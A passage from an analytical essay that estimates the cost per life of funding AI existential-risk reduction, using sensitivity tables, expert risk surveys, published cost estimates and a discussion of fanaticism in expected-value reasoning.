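The total is about 0.0103v. If ten billion people live in each century, that is 103 million lives, at roughly $10 each. Without the 1% credence in lasting safety, it would be 3.4 million lives, at about $295 each. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. Comparing these figures treats a life lived because humanity survived as equal to the life of a child saved from malaria, and many people would deny that.

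Greaves and colleagues reach a higher figure, even though they suppose that £1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by only 0.001 percentage points, a tenth as much as in our example. They conclude that a £10,000 donation does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the best short-term charities save about four for the same money. Their expected future population is 100 trillion, which equals 10,000 centuries with ten billion people in each, so they in effect give full weight to a future that our example gives 1%.

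### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0103v | $10 |
| Constant risk is 2% per century instead of 20% | 0.0130v | $8 |
| The uniform prior's 39% goes to constant risk | 0.0105v | $10 |
| Evidence favours our century being decisive by 100 to 1 | 0.0142v | $7 |
| Lasting safety comes after five dangerous centuries instead of one | 0.0044v | $23 |
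| Credence in lasting safety is 0.1% | 0.0013v | $75 |
| Later risk under lasting safety is 0.1% per century | 0.0013v | $75 |
| Later risk under lasting safety is one in a million | 1.0003v | 10 cents |
| The programme removes 0.001 points | 0.0010v | $97 |

The total depends most on the programme's effect, the credence in lasting safety and the later risk. A tenfold change in any of these changes the total by a factor of almost ten or more. The present level of risk assumed in the constant-risk case makes little difference, and neither does how we divide the other 99% of our credence.

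The dispute about priors affects the answer mainly through the 1% credence in lasting safety, because lasting safety requires the danger to be concentrated in this century. Lasting safety would contribute more than the other two possibilities combined unless that credence fell to about 1 in 3,000 or lower.

Two simplifications probably make the total too high. The example treats a future under AI control as worthless, which overstates the stakes if an AI civilisation would have some value. It also assumes that the programme works equally well in every case. A civilisation that is about to make itself safe for a million years may be unusually good at handling danger, so a further billion dollars would make less difference.

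### How large the danger is

The calculation uses only the number of percentage points removed, not the total AI risk. But the total risk affects how plausible that number is. Removing 0.01 points would eliminate a thousandth of a 10% risk but a two-hundredth of a 2% risk.

The most recent expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives results from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of the world's people within some five-year period by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. In that case, the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

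A catastrophe of that size needn't be existential, and other surveys use an even lower threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the next five years. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities if organisations and governments add no further safeguards. But a million deaths or $100 billion of damage was enough to count as catastrophic, so this figure is little guide to the risk of extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a separate estimate of roughly 3% for the risk of extinction from AI this century, which comes from an earlier forecasting tournament.

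Well-known individuals often give higher estimates. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, Elon Musk about 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10 to 20%. Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

Estimates of the risk from AI depend on how one combines people's guesses, whom one asks and how one words the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers, asked in a 2023 survey about the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People who had come to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50% when asked a slightly reworded version of the question. *Artificial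 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers, and that no expert has a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI.

A range of 2 to 20% seems reasonable for the example. This tenfold uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty about what money can do.

### What a billion dollars buys

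Efforts to prevent extinction can't be tested in a randomised trial, because that would take several copies of the world. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the forecaster NunoSempere (2026) instead estimates how much all technical AI safety researchers have together lowered existential risk and divides that by what they cost. The work was already several years old when it appeared. Its inputs are guesses that the researchers have lowered the risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, that there are 300 to 10,000 of them, that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that they have worked for three to seven years on average.

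The resulting cost is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each 0.01-point reduction, with a median of about $27 million. The mean is $94 billion, more than 3,000 times the median, because simulated cases in which research achieves almost nothing dominate the average. But expected value depends on the average reduction per dollar, and inverting that gives only about $7 million per 0.01 points. As with the average of 1/N, it matters greatly whether one averages before or after dividing.

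Other guesses are less optimistic. NunoSempere reports an example from Rethink Priorities in which spending $8 to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6 percentage points, or $130 to $330 million per 0.01 points. (The post gives the latter figure as $1.6 to $4 million, which is about eighty times too low.) The illustrative $1 billion is therefore towards the expensive end of these estimates. That seems right for a large new programme, since the best projects already have funding and each further researcher will probably add less.

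There is better evidence that particular safeguards could work, although it too consists of forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Such measures depend more on legislation than on spending, so a modest sum that helps pass a law might achieve more than a much larger research budget.

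Safety work can also increase the risk. NunoSempere notes that people from the community that worried early about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success drew in competitors. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.05 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.01 points, as in the example, but slightly worse odds would make it zero or negative.

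A donor could also save the money, and Greaves and colleagues suggest a fund that pays out when a good opportunity arises. But one opportunity they name is the period before advanced AI comes into wide use, and that may be now. If money grows by 5% a year after inflation, waiting five years multiplies it by 1.28. If there is a 30% chance that the important decisions will have been made by then, the expected effect of waiting is 0.7 × 1.28, or about 0.9 times that of spending today. In that case, waiting makes sense only if donors expect to learn enough in the meantime to spend the money noticeably better.

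### Counting only people alive today

Someone who doubts every estimate of the far future can count only the people alive today. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. That is still less than $5,000, but the advantage shrinks if the danger is decades away, because many of these people will have died of other causes by then.

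In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley make a case of this kind using the methods that American agencies already use to judge safety rules. They define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) gives a 17% risk over a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the risk over the next ten years is 1.85%. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

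They propose a set of measures, including vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the measures save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
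2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which by itself would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio of benefits to costs is over 20.

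The weakest part of the estimate is the reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. They defend it only by saying that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. Most of the money also goes to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI. But the AI portion is easy to justify because it is so small. On their most cautious figures, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

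In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then face a single risk of extinction. Without spending on safety, that risk is 1%. Half of it is unavoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, leaving 0.75%.

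Jones finds that people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, they should spend 29.5%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with widely varying assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" in an article by Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches.

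These percentages seem too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. But Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at about 1.2 years of GDP, and this spending removes only a third of it. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with the value of a single year's consumption. If we count the cost of all ten years, the best amount under the baseline assumptions is zero. For 15.8% to be the best amount, the risk would have to be 10% instead of 1%, or a life would have to be worth ten times as much.

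Jones's broader conclusion can still hold after this correction, because Jones is so pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. If a year of American GDP buys a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point, each 0.01 points costs about $1.2 trillion, 1,200 times the price in our example. At our price, $1 billion would save 33,000 American lives in expectation, worth $330 billion on Jones's valuation. The first few billion dollars would then clearly be worth spending, whatever the right share of GDP turned out to be.

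The commenter who gave the $5,000 figure objects to Jones's method because global health charities can save a life for about 1/2,000 of $10 million. This objection is strong for a donor, who can send money anywhere, but weaker for a government that would otherwise spend the money on a new road barrier. The table shows how the comparison depends on the price of reducing risk.

| Price of 0.01 points | Cost per life, present people only | Cost per life without lasting safety | Cost per life, all three possibilities |
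|---|---|---|---|
| $27 million (NunoSempere's median) | $34 | $8 | 26 cents |
| $1 billion (the example) | $1,250 | $295 | $10 |
| $40 billion (Shulman and Thornley's minimum effect) | $50,000 | $12,000 | $390 |
| $1.2 trillion (Jones's baseline) | $1.5 million | $350,000 | $12,000 |

Leaving out the far future also changes what is worth doing. For most people now alive, postponing a catastrophe by sixty years is nearly as good as preventing it (unless they also lose the cures and other benefits that AI would have brought), though it does little for a future of a million centuries. And a catastrophe that kills 99% of people becomes almost as bad as one that kills everyone, whereas Parfit thought that killing everyone would be far worse.

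Shulman and Thornley consider the more modest argument better suited to governments because the longtermist one "overshoots". In our example, a government that valued all 103 million expected lives at $7 million each would be willing to pay $720 trillion to remove 0.01 points of risk, which is about seven times the world's annual output and more than voters would accept. Shulman and Thornley add that if governments applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes, they would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would. That could well be true while cheap measures remain unfunded, but it is less likely to be true once they have been funded.

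### A small chance of an enormous payoff

About 97% of the total in our example comes from a possibility with a credence of 1%. Critics of longtermism often object to relying on small chances of vast benefits, and philosophers discuss this objection under the name of fanaticism. Jeffrey Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023) defines fanaticism as the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that getting it with that probability is better than getting the first good for certain. Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the size of the future implies that lowering existential risk by one in a trillion trillion would be better than saving 100,000 lives. People who chose that reduction would almost certainly let the 100,000 die without preventing an existential catastrophe.

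Yet the view is hard to avoid. Suppose you can save a million lives for certain, and someone offers you a 99.9% chance of saving a billion instead. That seems a good trade, and so does swapping it for a 99.8% chance of saving a trillion. If you accept every such trade, you end up with a minute chance of saving an unimaginable number. To avoid that, you have to turn down a vastly greater good at some point because it is very slightly less likely. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who developed this argument, call this refusal timidity.

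They also argue that timid people must let their choices depend on strangers in distant galaxies. A 90% chance of creating a trillion happy lives is plainly better than a separate 1% chance of creating a thousand. Now suppose that a thousand happy people live in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the 90% chance would succeed. Counting everyone, the choice is now between a 90% chance of a trillion plus a thousand lives and a 91% chance of a thousand. If people we can't affect shouldn't change our decision, the first option is still better, and we have accepted a slightly lower chance of a much larger payoff, which is the kind of trade that leads to fanaticism.

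Russell shows that this independence from distant people creates another problem. Suppose a lottery creates two happy lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8 and so on. Two other lotteries have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case, so both are worse than the first. Two copies of the better lottery, one here and one far away, should therefore be better than the two worse ones together. But we can link the worse lotteries so that whenever one of them creates a single life, the other creates one less than twice what the better lottery would have. Together they then always create exactly as many lives as two copies of the better one, so they can't be worse. So either distant people matter to our choices, or the number of happy lives isn't all that counts.

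Hayden Wilkinson's argument about how new information should affect our choices has similar difficulties. Russell finds neither argument persuasive, doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent view is very strange.

One way to reject fanaticism is to say that value has an upper limit, so that no future is good enough to justify certain sacrifices for a tiny chance of bringing it about. Another is to ignore very small probabilities, but then the answer depends on how we divide up an action. Our programme lowers the risk by one in 10,000. If 100,000 people fund it with $10,000 each, each donation lowers the risk by one in a billion. Donors who ignored such small chances would all keep their money, even though none of them would ignore the one-in-10,000 reduction they could achieve together.

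The programme's chance of securing the long future is one in a million, far smaller than 1%, because lasting safety must be possible and the programme must make the difference. The chance is that small mainly because the programme's effect is only one in 10,000, and this effect is just as small when we count only people alive today. Agencies routinely work with risks of that size. Shulman and Thornley note that agencies often derive the value of a life from what people will pay to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000.

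With a credence of one in a trillion, the chance of both would be one in 10 quadrillion, and the future would have to be ten billion times larger to contribute as much to the total as it would with a credence of 1%. We can also do something to check a credence of 1%, because forecasters make many predictions at around that level and we can see how often they come true. Evidence about whether institutions and technology are making the world safer could reasonably move it to 3% or 0.3%. Nobody can tell whether a credence should be one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, although the difference would change the total a thousandfold. At that level, it is also easy to imagine equally likely ways for the same action to do enormous harm.

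This doesn't fully answer the objection, because expected value theory gives no reason to stop at 1%. If we also give a 0.01% credence to the risk falling to one in a billion per century, that possibility adds 10v, about a thousand times the previous total. An even less likely and even safer future could add more. The figure of $10 per life therefore depends on which possibilities we included.

Whether the objection should change anyone's decision depends on the price of reducing risk. Compared with a charity that saves a life for $5,000, the programme is worth funding at up to $4 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction if we count only people alive today, and at up to $17 billion if we also count future people but leave out the possibility of lasting safety. Including the 1% credence in lasting safety raises the limit to about $520 billion. A donor who rejects fanaticism can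 therefore still fund the programme if the price is $1 billion, but at $40 billion the case for funding it depends almost entirely on that 1% credence.
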